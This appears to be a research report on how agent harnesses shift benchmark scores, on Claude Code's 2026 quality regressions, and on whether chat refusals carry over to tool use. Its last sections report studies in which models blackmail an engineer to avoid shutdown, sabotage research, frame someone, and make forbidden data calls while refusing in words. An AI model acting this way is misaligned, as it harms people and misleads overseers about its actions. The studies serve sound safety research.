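GPT-5 in Codex ended many runs with a short report to an absent user, including offers such as "If you want, I can also commit these changes to git." METR suspects that the model didn't realise it was in an automated test, and that working without dialogue was unfamiliar to it. Opus 4.5 in Claude Code sometimes followed its plan too closely. In one run, it noticed only at the fourth and last step that its solution was poor, and submitted it anyway. People mostly use these programs interactively, and a closing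 report or visible plan helps them check on the work, but it may not help an agent that works alone.

Different baselines may help explain why the CORE-Bench and METR results differ. On METR's tasks, Claude Code was compared with a plain loop that left most decisions to the model, while on CORE-Bench it was compared with CORE-Agent, whose instructions may have held the model back. The jump on CORE-Bench may therefore be due more to CORE-Agent's weaknesses than to Claude Code's strengths. Running Opus 4.5 in ReAct on CORE-Bench would test this.

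### From no difference to 39 points

Several papers from 2026 test the same models in more than one harness. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) collects results from the Princeton project on a small version of SWE-bench Verified. The largest study, *Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026), ran ten models in seven harnesses on 274 general work tasks. *PolyWorkBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports results on workplace tasks that mix several languages. In *BankerToolBench* (Lau, Dücker and colleagues, 2026), agents prepared the spreadsheets, slides and reports that junior investment bankers produce.

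The table shows how much some models' scores changed with the harness, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Source | Model | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 34 (HAL Generalist) | 68 (SWE-agent) |
| Yao and colleagues | GPT-5.6 Sol | 66.5 (Nanobot) | 73.1 (OpenClaw) |
| Yao and colleagues | Qwen3.8-27B | 25.9 (Goose) | 65.1 (OpenCode) |
| *PolyWorkBench* | Claude Opus 4.8 | 69.8 (Codex) | 92.3 (Claude Code) |
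| *PolyWorkBench* | GLM-5.1 | 78.1 (Codex) | 79.0 (Hermes) |
| Lau and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.6 | 52.9 (Goose) | 53.2 (OpenCode) |
| Lau and colleagues | GPT-5.2 | 54.5 (OpenHands) | 56.7 (Goose) |

The PolyWorkBench scores are the best of up to three runs for each pair of model and harness, so they somewhat overstate typical performance. The Harness-Bench scores come from a single run. The BankerToolBench scores average three runs, and they differ about as much between harnesses as between runs. Running time on BankerToolBench varied much more between harnesses. GPT-5.2 took about 1,771 seconds per task in OpenHands and 977 in OpenCode.

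A harness can change scores by a large amount without changing how models rank. In the Princeton results, GPT-5 scored 46% in SWE-agent and 12% in HAL Generalist, a general-purpose harness. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also lost 34 points, so it led GPT-5 by 22 points in both. These two models fit the simple case described at the start, in which a score is the sum of one term for the model and one for the harness. The pattern didn't hold for o4-mini, which lost nearly 48 points.

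Yao and colleagues measure departures from that simple case with

I(m, h) = Q(m, h) − Q(m) − Q(h) + Q,

where Q(m, h) is the score of a model in a harness, Q(m) is the model's average over all harnesses, Q(h) is the harness's average over all models, and Q is the overall average. Qwen3.8-27B averages 52.8, Goose averages 62.5 and the overall average is 65.0. If the effects simply added up, Qwen would score 52.8 + 62.5 − 65.0 = 50.3 in Goose. It actually scored 25.9, about 24 points lower.

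Qwen is an extreme case. The other nine models' scores varied by only 5.0 to 9.5 points across the seven harnesses. Yao and colleagues also used some of the tasks to choose the best harness for each model, then tested these choices on the rest. Compared with one shared harness, this raised the share of fully completed tasks by 2.5 to 2.7 points and hardly changed the average score. For ordinary work, matching the harness to the model seems to help a little on average, though a bad match can greatly lower a model's score.

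### A reversal between two leading models

A much larger disagreement appears in Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Right Fit*, which tested five models in four harnesses that accept models from different companies. It also ran Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code and GPT-6 Astra in Codex. These are the numbers of tasks that the two models solved out of 63 from Terminal-Bench 4, a set of hard command-line jobs:

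| Harness | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-6 Astra | Claude's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | 36 | 31 | +5 |
| openJiuwen | 26 | 34 | −8 |
| DeepSeek Harness | 22 | 33 | −11 |
| PI | 19 | 38 | −19 |
| Its own company's program | 31 | 35 | −4 |

GPT-6 Astra solves twice as many tasks as Claude Opus 5 in PI but slightly fewer in OpenHands, so which model looks better depends on the agent program used to test them.

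Only one run per task counts, so the results are partly chance. The standard error of each number is about four tasks, so Claude's lead in OpenHands could easily be luck. But that lead changed by 24 tasks between OpenHands and PI, about three times the standard error of the change. The harness very probably affected the two models differently, even if Claude isn't really better in OpenHands.

*PolyWorkBench* reports another case in which two models swapped rank between agent programs. In Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.923 out of 1 and GLM-5.2 scored 0.855. In Codex, Opus 4.8 fell to 0.698 and GLM-5.2 rose to 0.887.

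### Why some pairs work better than others

One likely reason is that models practise with particular tools during training, as the CORE-Bench organisers suspected of the Claude 4.5 models. *Finding the Right Fit* cites work on Polar, a system that trains models inside existing agent programs. Training a model in Qwen Code, its own developer's program, raised its score by 0.6 points, while training the same model in Codex raised it by 22.6 points. The model had probably already learned to use Qwen Code, so more practice there helped little. *Finding the Right Fit* also cites a paper which found that agents trained in a minimal program performed much worse when their tools changed.

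If companies train models for their own agent programs, the benefit isn't reliable. In *Finding the Right Fit*, Claude Opus 5 got its highest scores with Claude Code on two of the three benchmarks, but it did better with OpenHands on Terminal-Bench 4. GPT-6 Astra never got its highest score with Codex.

A fault in the harness can also look like a poor match between model and harness, because some models avoid the fault and others don't. PI's shell has no time limit by default, so a command that never finishes can use up the rest of the run. In a task that involved moving text in a picture, Kimi K3 sent the image editor GIMP a script without the command to quit, and GIMP waited for more input. In PI, the model received no further output and failed when its 40 minutes ran out. In openJiuwen, the shell stopped the command after 300 seconds and reported a timeout. The model then identified the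 missing quit command, found that GIMP had already saved the picture, checked it and finished within 11 minutes. GPT-6 Astra is less vulnerable to this fault because it set its own time limits on more than half of its shell commands in PI.

OpenHands, by contrast, ends a run if the model keeps repeating the same failed action. This rule stopped 55 runs, 48 of them by Kimi K3, which kept sending an edit without the text to insert. The rule saves money when a model is stuck, but it can also end a run when a clearer error message might have let the model recover.

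Yao and colleagues traced some of Qwen's trouble in Goose to a similar mismatch. In 261 runs, Qwen called unavailable tools 69 times, and 68 of those calls were for a file-reading tool. Goose offers a shell, which can also read files, and other models used it. OpenCode has the file-reading tool that Qwen expected. In Nanobot, the problem was the harness's memory compaction. In 38 of 237 runs with DeepSeek V4 Flash, it replaced the results of tool calls before the model had seen them. In one run, the model kept rereading small pieces of code and didn't start writing its repair until its 46th request.

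A model that recovers well from such problems should depend less on the harness. In Harness-Bench, models with higher average scores did vary less from harness to harness, with a rank correlation of −0.76. But even for GPT-5.6 Sol, which had the highest average score, the share of tasks completed in full varied by about 9 points across harnesses.

The effect of the harness also depends on the type of task. On BankerToolBench, models did better when the prompt explained banking conventions and the expected format. Changing the harness doesn't supply that knowledge, which may be why scores were so similar across the three harnesses. Results on long command-line jobs depend more on timeouts and error messages, and results on ARC-AGI-3 depended on what the harness let the model remember.

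A limit on requests can decide the result when one harness takes more steps than another. GPT-5.6 Sol made an average of 38 requests per task in Nanobot and between 9 and 15 in the other harnesses. It made more than 40 requests on 85 tasks in Nanobot, and 51 of those runs scored at least 0.80 out of 1. A limit of 40 requests would have cut off all the runs that went over 40. Extra steps don't always help, though. With this model, Nanobot cost nearly three times as much as OpenClaw, but the model fully completed 24.8% of tasks in Nanobot and 31.0% in OpenClaw.

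### Whether every score should name its harness

Zhang and colleagues argue that scores for long tasks aren't valid comparisons between models unless the testers disclose the harness. They go further and claim that, among models of similar ability, the harness often affects the score more than the model does. To test this, they compare two variances. In the notation used earlier,

HV(m) = variance of S(m, w) over harnesses w,

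MV(w) = variance of S(m, w) over models m.

In one study, three models each attempted 100 SWE-bench Verified problems twice in each of three harnesses. The simplest harness had no retries or checks, while the most elaborate checked the model's work and could return to an earlier state.

| Model | Minimal | Improved | Full | HV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5 | 56.5 | 65.5 | 29.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0 | 58.5 | 63.5 | 12.2 |
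| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0 | 59.0 | 60.5 | 13.7 |
| MV | 1.7 | 1.2 | 4.2 | |

The average HV is 18.5 and the average MV is 2.4, a ratio of 7.8. This shows that switching to a better harness can raise scores more than switching to a rival model. But Zhang and colleagues chose models with nearly equal scores on a coding leaderboard and harnesses designed to differ, so a high ratio was likely. Including a weaker model would have changed the ratio. On Terminal-Bench 4, DeepSeek V4 Pro solved between 2 and 6 of the 63 tasks in the four shared harnesses, while GPT-6 Astra never solved fewer than 31.

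They also count six ranking reversals in nine comparisons, each between two models in two harnesses. This is weak evidence of a real interaction between model and harness. If the three models were equally good and their scores differed only by chance, about half of the comparisons would still show a reversal. Some of the leads are half a point, which is one more problem solved in one of the two runs.

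The case for disclosure doesn't depend on the stronger claim. It is enough that a change of harness can sometimes be worth more than the gap between two competing models, and CORE-Bench and Terminal-Bench 4 show that it can. Zhang and colleagues propose a "Harness Card" to go with each score. It would describe:

- where the agent runs and how many steps and how much time it has
- its tools
- how the harness manages context
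- when it retries or stops
- what it logs
- how it checks answers
- what the agent has permission to do

For comparisons between models, they would either use one disclosed harness throughout or test at least two models in at least two harnesses.

Even a common harness can suit one model better than another, as with ARC-AGI-3. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 9 points higher than Claude Opus 4.5 with CORE-Agent, but 36 points lower with Claude Code. A tester who used only CORE-Agent, the common harness, would have got a misleading ranking even though the procedure was fair.

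Others expect better models to make the harness unimportant. Zhang and colleagues reply that Anthropic has redesigned parts of Claude Code as its models improved instead of removing them. The strong results with a plain shell on SWE-bench Verified support the first view. The Terminal-Bench 4 results don't fully support either view, because PI, a harness with only four tools, was the best one for GPT-6 Astra and the worst for Claude Opus 5.

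Giving only the harness's name is also not enough. *Harness-Bench* used version 2.1.220 of Claude Code, and *Finding the Right Fit* used version 2.1.251. *Finding the Right Fit* also changed OpenHands's default limits, which would have capped each output at 16,000 tokens. A useful disclosure therefore needs to include the version, any changed settings and the limits on time, steps and tokens. Reporting these takes almost no effort for whoever ran the test. It won't stop a company from reporting only the results from its most flattering harness, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge, but it lets others repeat the test and try a different harness.

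Testing every model in several harnesses is much more expensive. One pass through the 63 Terminal-Bench 4 tasks with GPT-6 Astra in DeepSeek Harness cost about $1,250, and repeated runs would multiply that. It makes sense to require harness details for every published score, and to ask for a second harness when the gap between two models is small or an important decision depends on the result.

The CORE-Bench organisers also want AI companies to disclose their harnesses, partly because they think a company that trains its model to work with its own program has a commercial advantage over independent developers, who have to adjust their programs to each new model. Later results cast doubt on this advantage, since independent harnesses beat Claude Code and Codex on some tests. To check whether the advantage exists, outsiders need the companies to report which program, version and settings produced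 their scores.

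## Claude Code in March and April 2026: product settings that made a model worse

Anthropic updates Claude Code very often. Its *Changelog* (2026) lists 14 releases between 7 and 18 April 2026. That spring, many users complained that Claude had become worse at programming. On 23 April, in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, Anthropic traced the complaints to three changes in the product. The changes also affected two related products, the Claude Agent SDK and Claude Cowork, but by the company's account they didn't affect its API.

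| Change | Dates Anthropic gives | Models | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Shorter waits |
| Old reasoning cleared on every turn, by mistake | 26 March to 10 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | A cheaper, faster return to idle sessions |
| Limit on the length of replies | 16 to 20 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 | Fewer output tokens |

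### Less reasoning by default

Claude Code sends an effort level with each request, which influences how long the model reasons before it acts. When Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in February, the default was high. Some users then complained that the model occasionally reasoned for so long that the screen seemed frozen, and that this used a lot of tokens. In Anthropic's tests, medium effort gave slightly worse results with much shorter waits on most tasks, so the company made medium the default.

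In its release note, Anthropic called medium effort "the sweet spot between speed and thoroughness" and explained how to change it. Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team, who posts on the forum Hacker News as bcherny, says the program also showed users a dialog about the change. One user who replied to him still hadn't noticed the change until output quality dropped sharply, and said he lost perhaps a day of work as a result.

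Users soon reported that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic responded with startup notices and a more visible effort selector, but most users stayed on medium. Anthropic restored the high default on 7 April, after more customers said they would rather start with high effort and lower it for simple tasks.

### How a saving became a loss of memory

A model has to process the whole conversation before it can write each response. To avoid repeating this work, Anthropic's servers keep the processed text in a cache. A new request can reuse the cache up to the point where its text differs from the earlier request, so usually only the latest message needs processing. The cache for a Claude Code session expires after an hour without activity.

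From 26 March, Claude Code cleared old reasoning when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. The servers would have to process the whole history again anyway, so a shorter history would cost less. Anthropic intended the program to do this once and then keep all new reasoning as usual, but a bug made it clear the older reasoning on every later turn too. Suppose a programmer asks for changes to a function and then takes a long lunch break:

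1. Before lunch, the model works out that it must keep the function's old name because another program uses it. The history contains both this reasoning and the model's edit.
2. After lunch, the programmer sends a new message. Claude Code clears the old reasoning, as intended. The edit is still there, but the reason for keeping the name is gone.
3. The model looks at the other program, works out the reason again and makes a second edit.
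4. On the next turn, the model reasons about a failing test. Because of the bug, Claude Code keeps only the latest block of reasoning, so the reason for keeping the name disappears again.
5. The model now sees an awkward name with no explanation. It may rename the function and break the other program.

If the user sent a message while the model was using a tool, Claude Code dropped even the reasoning from the current turn. Anthropic says this explains the forgetfulness, repetition and odd tool choices that users reported.

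Each deletion also changed the text of the history, so the cache no longer matched from that point on. For a cache that lasts an hour, writing costs twice the normal input price and reading costs a tenth, according to *Thinking Depth Regression* (2026), a developer's blog post about the episode. Writing a history of 100,000 tokens to the cache again instead of reading it would therefore raise the cost from the equivalent of 10,000 ordinary input tokens to 200,000. Anthropic believes these extra cache misses caused separate complaints that usage limits were running out too fast.

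The bug limited the model in the sense defined at the start, because the same weights gave worse results at a higher cost. The effort change is a less clear case, since users got faster answers and used fewer tokens in return.

In a Hacker News thread started by 6keZbCECT2uB, Cherny explained that the team had wanted to clear part of the context because a user who came back to a conversation of 900,000 tokens would use up a large part of their limit with a single message. The team had tried advising users on social media and showing a tip inside the program. It had also tried removing old messages or old tool results, but removing reasoning worked best.

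Idle sessions, which Anthropic called a corner case, are normal for some people. Willison (2026), in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, counted 11 such sessions open on his computer and estimated that he spent more time in them than in new ones. Even without the bug, Claude Code would have removed the model's earlier reasoning from these sessions without the user's approval. One user in the thread suggested a fairer design, in which the program would show how much of the limit the full history would use and let people decide whether to drop the reasoning.

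### Twenty-five words between tool calls

Opus 4.7, which Anthropic released on 16 April, tends to write a lot. This helps it with hard problems but uses more output tokens. Anthropic therefore added an instruction to Claude Code's system prompt that limited text between tool calls to 25 words and final responses to 100 words, unless the task needed more detail. Anthropic had found no loss of quality in several weeks of internal testing.

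While investigating the complaints, Anthropic removed lines from the system prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and the company withdrew the limit on 20 April. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* and The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls* both describe this as a 3% drop in quality, which is too general because Anthropic doesn't name the evaluation or give results for the others. Anthropic also says the limit caused harm in combination with other prompt changes.

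### Why the causes took weeks to find

Anthropic began investigating in early March. The changes affected different groups of users at different times, so the complaints had no obvious single cause, and at first the company couldn't distinguish them from the usual variation in feedback. Between 26 March and 7 April, for example, one user might have had both lower effort and missing reasoning, while another who had chosen high effort and never left a session idle had neither.

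The caching bug passed human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software tests and use by Anthropic's own staff. It appeared only after a session had been idle for an hour, so a test that started a fresh session wouldn't trigger it. Two unrelated experiments also made it harder to reproduce. One ran only inside the company, and the other changed how Claude Code displayed reasoning, which suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions. Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause. When it later had its models review the faulty code, Opus 4.7 found the bug but Opus 4.6 didn't.

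A small drop from a prompt change is hard to detect for another reason. Suppose a model solves 70% of 500 tasks before a change and 67% afterwards. For two independent runs, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.70 · 0.30/500 + 0.67 · 0.33/500) ≈ 2.9 points,

so the drop could easily be chance. The test would need about 1,900 tasks for a 3-point drop to be twice the standard error.

Users had even less information. The release notes for 16 April don't mention the length limit, and those for 10 April list dozens of fixes but not the one for the caching bug.

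### What an outside audit measured

The best-known outside analysis came from Stella Laurenzo, an AI director at the chip maker AMD, who posted it on GitHub. TechRadar's *Claude cannot be trusted to perform complex engineering tasks* quotes her as saying that every senior engineer on her team reported similar experiences. The data came from Ben Vanik's sessions, and Claude wrote the text. The same figures appear in *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (benvanik, 2026), which covers 6,852 session files and 234,760 tool calls. These measurements come directly from the logs:

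| | 30 January–12 February | 13 February–7 March | 8–23 March |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files read per edit | 6.6 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| Edits to files the model hadn't recently read | 6.2% | 24.2% | 33.7% |
| User interruptions per 1,000 tool calls | 0.9 | 1.9 | 5.9 |

A script to detect the model stopping early or avoiding responsibility also never triggered before 8 March, but triggered 173 times in the following 17 days. This is weaker evidence because Vanik wrote the script in response to such behaviour.

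The table shows a large shift in how the model worked in these sessions, but Anthropic's three changes don't explain most of it. Files read per edit fell from 5.2 in the week of 9 February to 2.8 in the week of 16 February, more than two weeks before the effort change. The caching bug began after the last period in the table, and the length limit came later still. InfoQ says the reported symptoms closely match the three causes, but the drop in files read came before all of them.

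Several other things changed in the same period. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in February, so some of the earliest sessions may have used a different model. Vanik also went from running one to three sessions at a time in February to five to ten or more in March. His percentages imply about 1,200 edits in the first period and about 15,000 in the last. Some of the change could therefore come from different work or less supervision.

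The audit's main inference is that the model was reasoning much less. Claude Code had stopped saving readable reasoning, so the audit estimated its length from the length of the encrypted signature attached to each reasoning block. Where both were available, signature length and reasoning length had a correlation of 0.97. The estimated typical reasoning length had fallen by 67% by late February. The audit suggests that Anthropic then made the decline invisible by hiding the reasoning.

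Cherny replied that hiding the reasoning affected only the display. He agreed that two other changes could have affected how long the model reasoned. One was the lower effort level, and the other was "adaptive thinking", introduced on 9 February, which lets the model decide how long to reason. Adaptive thinking fits the timing of the decline found in the audit much better than anything in Anthropic's later report. But shorter reasoning isn't necessarily worse, and the audit didn't include an experiment that changed only the amount of reasoning.

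Little evidence supports another inference, that Anthropic rationed reasoning when its servers were busy. According to the audit, the ratio between the best and worst hours of the day grew from 2.6 to 8.8, but the best hour had only 13 samples and the next best had 50. Without those two hours, the ratio is again about 2.6.

Later evidence from Cherny supports part of the complaint about reasoning. He examined five sessions from a user who was already using high effort. He reported that the model had produced no reasoning on the turns where it invented facts, such as a version number, while its answers on turns with deep reasoning were correct. He suggested turning adaptive thinking off while the team investigated. One user said this helped enormously, but another still got poor results. Anthropic's report of 23 April doesn't list adaptive thinking as a cause or include the investigation's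 findings.

### Telling a changed product from a changed model

In principle, outsiders could distinguish product problems from model problems by regularly running the same tasks in Claude Code and in a fixed harness that calls the API. If scores fell only in Claude Code, the product would be the likely cause. The test would need long and interrupted sessions to catch something like the caching bug, and enough tasks to detect a drop of a few points.

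Users can also record what Claude Code sends to Anthropic, as systima did to compare two harnesses in *Claude Code sends 33k tokens before reading the prompt; OpenCode sends 7k*. Such a recording could reveal a new system prompt or a different effort level, but it can't show what happens on Anthropic's servers. Users can't read the model's full reasoning either. In *The text in Claude Code’s “Extended Thinking” output is not authentic*, McCanna found only an encrypted signature in his local logs, and he says the API returns a summary unless a customer has an enterprise agreement.

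Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline*, cites tests by the security company Veracode as a sign of the decline. Opus 4.7 introduced a security flaw in 52% of coding tasks in those tests, but the older Opus 4.1 did so in 51%. The tests therefore show a lasting weakness, with no clear sign of a recent decline.

### Defaults as a form of control

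Users could always choose high effort, but most got the default. Some who stayed on medium were probably satisfied with faster answers, while others may not have noticed the setting or known that it affected the quality of their code. Staying on medium is therefore weak evidence of what they wanted. The complaints may also be a poor guide to what most users wanted, because the people who complained may not be typical.

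Anthropic also restored high effort more gradually than its report suggests. On 7 April, the company restored it for Team and Enterprise customers and for people who used Claude Code with an API key or through another company's cloud. Individual subscribers on the Pro and Max plans who used the 4.6 models waited about two more weeks, according to Anthropic's *Week 17 · April 20–24, 2026* (2026). Anthropic's release note lists their change under version 2.1.117, one version after the release that supposedly fixed all three problems.

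Longer reasoning brings in more money from API customers, who pay for each token, but mostly adds to Anthropic's costs for Pro and Max subscribers, who pay a flat fee. This difference fits the widespread suspicion that the company was short of computing power, but doesn't prove that a shortage determined the default. Anthropic told Nolan that demand had stretched its infrastructure, but maintained that the problems had specific technical causes.

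The company also says it never intentionally degrades its models. That is consistent with its account of the caching bug and the length limit, which it didn't expect to lower quality. But with the effort setting, it knowingly accepted slightly worse results in exchange for speed. Nolan reports that some users felt "gaslit" because the company's early replies implied that they were to blame. LeadDev quotes an outside engineer who welcomed the 23 April report but noted that it came about seven weeks after the first change.

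### The remedies and later versions

Anthropic reset every subscriber's usage limits and promised several changes to its testing:

- More employees will use the same version of Claude Code as the public.
- Every system prompt change will go through a broad set of evaluations on each model.
- Changes that might reduce intelligence will reach users gradually, after a longer trial period.

Anthropic also opened an account on X to explain product decisions. One Reddit user claimed that instructions to be brief remained in the system prompt after 20 April. InfoQ reports that this claim was independently confirmed, and argues that the user's workaround improved the results, which supports Anthropic's finding that the length limit did harm. But the workaround addressed five problems at once, so we can't tell which of them mattered.

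Later versions give users more control over some of these trade-offs. Since late April, Claude Code has offered to summarise large, old sessions before rereading them. Anthropic's *What's new* (2026) shows that Opus 4.8 launched in May with high effort as the default. In August, the company added a "Concise" style that users can select for shorter answers. It kept adaptive thinking, which was on by default when Sonnet 5 launched in Claude Code that summer. Anyone who uses the program can see the new defaults, but outsiders still depend on Anthropic to say whether it tests every prompt change, as it promised to.

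## Whether conduct learned in conversation holds when a model acts with tools

The faults in Claude Code affected how well a model worked, but the layers around a model can also affect what it agrees to do. Developers have mostly taught and tested good conduct in conversation, where a model can refuse a harmful request in words. A model with tools must also avoid taking the harmful action. In experiments from 2026, models often refused a request in chat but carried out a similar one when they had tools.

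### Refusals before chat training

In *Base LLMs refuse too*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) gave 100 harmful requests to three small base models, which only continue text. They laid out each request as a user's turn followed by the start of an assistant's turn. The base models refused 48% of the harmful requests on average, and their chat versions refused 90%. Both refused about 3% of harmless requests. Chat training therefore strengthened a tendency to refuse harmful requests that these models already had.

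Meta's LLaMA 1 7B base model refused about 48% of the harmful requests, although its web data predates ChatGPT, so it could not have learned to refuse from ChatGPT answers posted online. The figure is rough because the test looked for replies that open with phrases such as "I cannot". The model's refusals were short and blunt, while its chat version gave long moral explanations. The other two base models could have learned to refuse from ChatGPT's answers. Commenters also pointed out that the developers of those two may have filtered the training text or added machine-written text, so they may not be pure base models.

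The text around a request strongly affected whether a model refused it. In a follow-up test, Pythia, an older base model, refused 13% of harmful requests when the prompt had only the labels "User" and "Assistant". It refused all of them after an introduction that described a helpful and polite assistant, though often by claiming not to understand. One commenter thought a base model would portray a "henchman" as less scrupulous than an "assistant". This fits the view that the assistant is one character among many. If refusing is part of that character, a prompt that gives the model tools and a job to do may bring out that character less strongly than a chat does.

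### Safety training that was mostly chat

Anthropic found a gap of this kind in its own models. Its "agentic misalignment" tests give a model tools, a goal, and a chance to do something clearly wrong in a fictional setting. In the best-known test, the model can blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down, and Claude Opus 4 did so up to 96% of the time.

Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of conversations without tools. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) concluded that this training hadn't taught the model how to behave when acting with tools, so it fell back on what it had learned in pre-training about AIs in dramatic stories. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Training a base model on stories about well-behaved AIs reduced misconduct, even though the stories weren't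 about blackmail.

They also considered whether later training had accidentally rewarded misconduct. If it had, misconduct should have increased as training went on, but it fell. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter account, adds that a scaled-down version of the company's safety training reduced misconduct only slightly before the improvement leveled off.

Kutasov and colleagues then trained Claude Sonnet 4 further in different ways. The table shows its average rate of misconduct on three tests, which involved blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

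| Further training | Amount of text | Misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 22% |
| Scenarios like the tests, in which the model behaves well | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar scenarios, in which the model also explains its values | 29 million tokens | 3% |
| More scenarios with explanations | 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Conversations in which a user asks for advice about an ethical dilemma | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

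The training in the last row used only conversations, yet it improved the model's conduct with tools. The improvement depended on the quality of the answers, which Claude had rewritten to fit Anthropic's written principles for it. When the researchers left out that step, the rate was 19%. The content of the earlier safety conversations therefore seems to have mattered more than their chat format.

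Another remedy was to add tool descriptions to ordinary safety conversations, even though the model never needed the tools. Kutasov and colleagues say this substantially reduced misconduct. However, the shorter account describes a small but significant increase in the speed of improvement, so the benefit was probably modest.

Every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on the blackmail test. Haiku 4.5's score is weak evidence of how it behaves in other situations, because Anthropic had trained it on similar scenarios. Anthropic had also trained Sonnet 4.5 on such scenarios, and it almost never resorted to blackmail, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations much more often than Opus 4.5 did. Anthropic later tested agents in a wide range of simulated workplaces and also found concerning behaviour.

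### The same request in words and as an action

Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, tested the gap directly on five open models. They wrote harmful requests about finance, healthcare, education and law, and gave each model the same request with and without tools. A set of fixed rules then checked whether a tool call was unsafe, for example because it requested protected data or skipped a required approval. Their main measure is

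Δ = (requests refused in chat that led to an unsafe tool call) / (all requests refused in chat).

The third column below shows Δ. The last column is calculated from the other reported figures and gives the same rate for requests the model had not refused in chat.

| Model | Refused in chat | Unsafe call after a refusal in chat | Unsafe call after no refusal in chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 75% | 52% | 62% |
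| Llama 3.1 70B | 76% | 23% | 48% |
| Mistral 7B | 44% | 29% | 41% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 63% | 13% | 24% |
| Command R 7B | 67% | 10% | 14% |

The third column would contain only zeros if refusals carried over completely, and the last two columns would match if a refusal in chat did not predict conduct with tools at all. For Qwen3 the last two columns nearly match, while for Llama a refusal in chat roughly halves the risk. The two models refused almost equally often in chat, so a tester who saw only the first column of scores would have missed this difference.

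Some of the gap may come from wording. When models had tools, the requests named particular tools to use, while the chat requests didn't mention tools. Giving the models the tool-style wording without any tools would separate the effect of the wording from the effect of having tools. Also, no program carried out the tool calls that Llama, Mistral and the others wrote in this test, so the models never had a chance to see a result and stop.

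Gupta and colleagues also measured an internal signal associated with refusal. It was weaker with tools than in chat in four of the five models, and a weak signal made an unsafe call more likely in all five. But restoring the signal to its chat level prevented only 13% to 34% of the unsafe calls in four models. It prevented 90% in Gemma, but almost always because the model stopped calling tools. The weaker signal therefore explains only part of the gap.

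A model can refuse a request in its reply while carrying it out with its tools. In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) gave tools for looking up sensitive records to six leading models of early 2026, then asked for data that the models shouldn't access. In one run, a model replied that it had to follow data protection rules, but it had also queried the records and exported a document. Even when the system prompt told the models to check that each action was authorised, this mismatch occurred 219 times, in about 5% of runs.

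When the system prompt encouraged tool use, GPT-5.2 ended 266 runs with a refusal, but it had already made a forbidden call in 211 of them. Cartagena and Teixeira judged refusal by the last message alone, which came after any tool calls. A model could therefore have looked at the data, recognised the problem and then refused. That is better than passing the data on, but anyone who read only the reply would think the model had not accessed the records.

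Adding the safety instruction to the system prompt raised the share of runs without a forbidden call from 31% to 73% for GPT-5.2 and from 80% to 95% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Cartagena and Teixeira attribute most of Claude's lead to the 74% of neutral-prompt runs in which it made no tool calls. But making no call is often the right response to a harmful request, so Claude's judgment may still have been better than the other models'.

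### Five harnesses in a simulated bank

These experiments compare chat with tools. Huyut (2026), in *The Harness Is the Model*, gave models tools throughout and changed the harness. He built a simulated bank with a 1,746-word manual, based partly on European Union law, and 156 customer cases. In some cases the right response was to act, for example by refunding a fee, and in others it was to refuse. A program checked every action the model took. Four open models handled all the cases in five harnesses:

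- In the pipeline, the bank's software looks everything up first, and the model then writes one list of actions and a message to the customer.
- In the tool loop, the model takes one step at a time with the whole manual in its prompt.
- In the search version, the model has to search for the relevant part of the manual.
- In the history version, the prompt also contains 80 harmless notes about the customer.
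- In the reviewer version, a second copy of the same model approves or blocks each action and message.

The table shows the percentage of cases in which the model neither broke a rule nor failed to do something it should have done.

| Model | Pipeline | Tool loop | Search | History | Reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 88.5 | 84.6 | 89.7 | 85.9 | 92.9 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 88.5 | 88.5 | 87.8 | 87.8 | 89.7 |
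| Qwen3.8 Flash Next | 91.7 | 89.7 | 82.1 | 88.5 | 93.6 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 93.6 | 92.3 | 89.7 | 91.7 | 92.3 |
| All four | 90.5 | 88.8 | 87.3 | 88.5 | 92.1 |

The averages differ by less than 5 points, but Qwen's scores vary by 11.5 points. Qwen ranks first of the four with the reviewer and last when it has to search the manual.

Each model's score has a standard error of about 2.5 points, so five independent scores would typically span about 6 points even if the harness made no difference. The real scores should vary less by chance, because every harness used the same cases. Tests that account for this found a clear harness effect for Qwen and DeepSeek V4 Flash, but none for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash.

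Huyut also tested whether the harness affected the four models differently, and got p = 0.07. If the effect were the same for every model, differences at least this large would still appear about 7% of the time. Researchers usually want less than 5%, so the changes in rank are a reason for caution but don't establish that the harness affects some models differently from others. He also cites a study by Gringras in which the harness explained only 0.5% of the variation in six models' safety scores, but that study mostly used question-and-answer tests, where a harness can change a model's behavior less.

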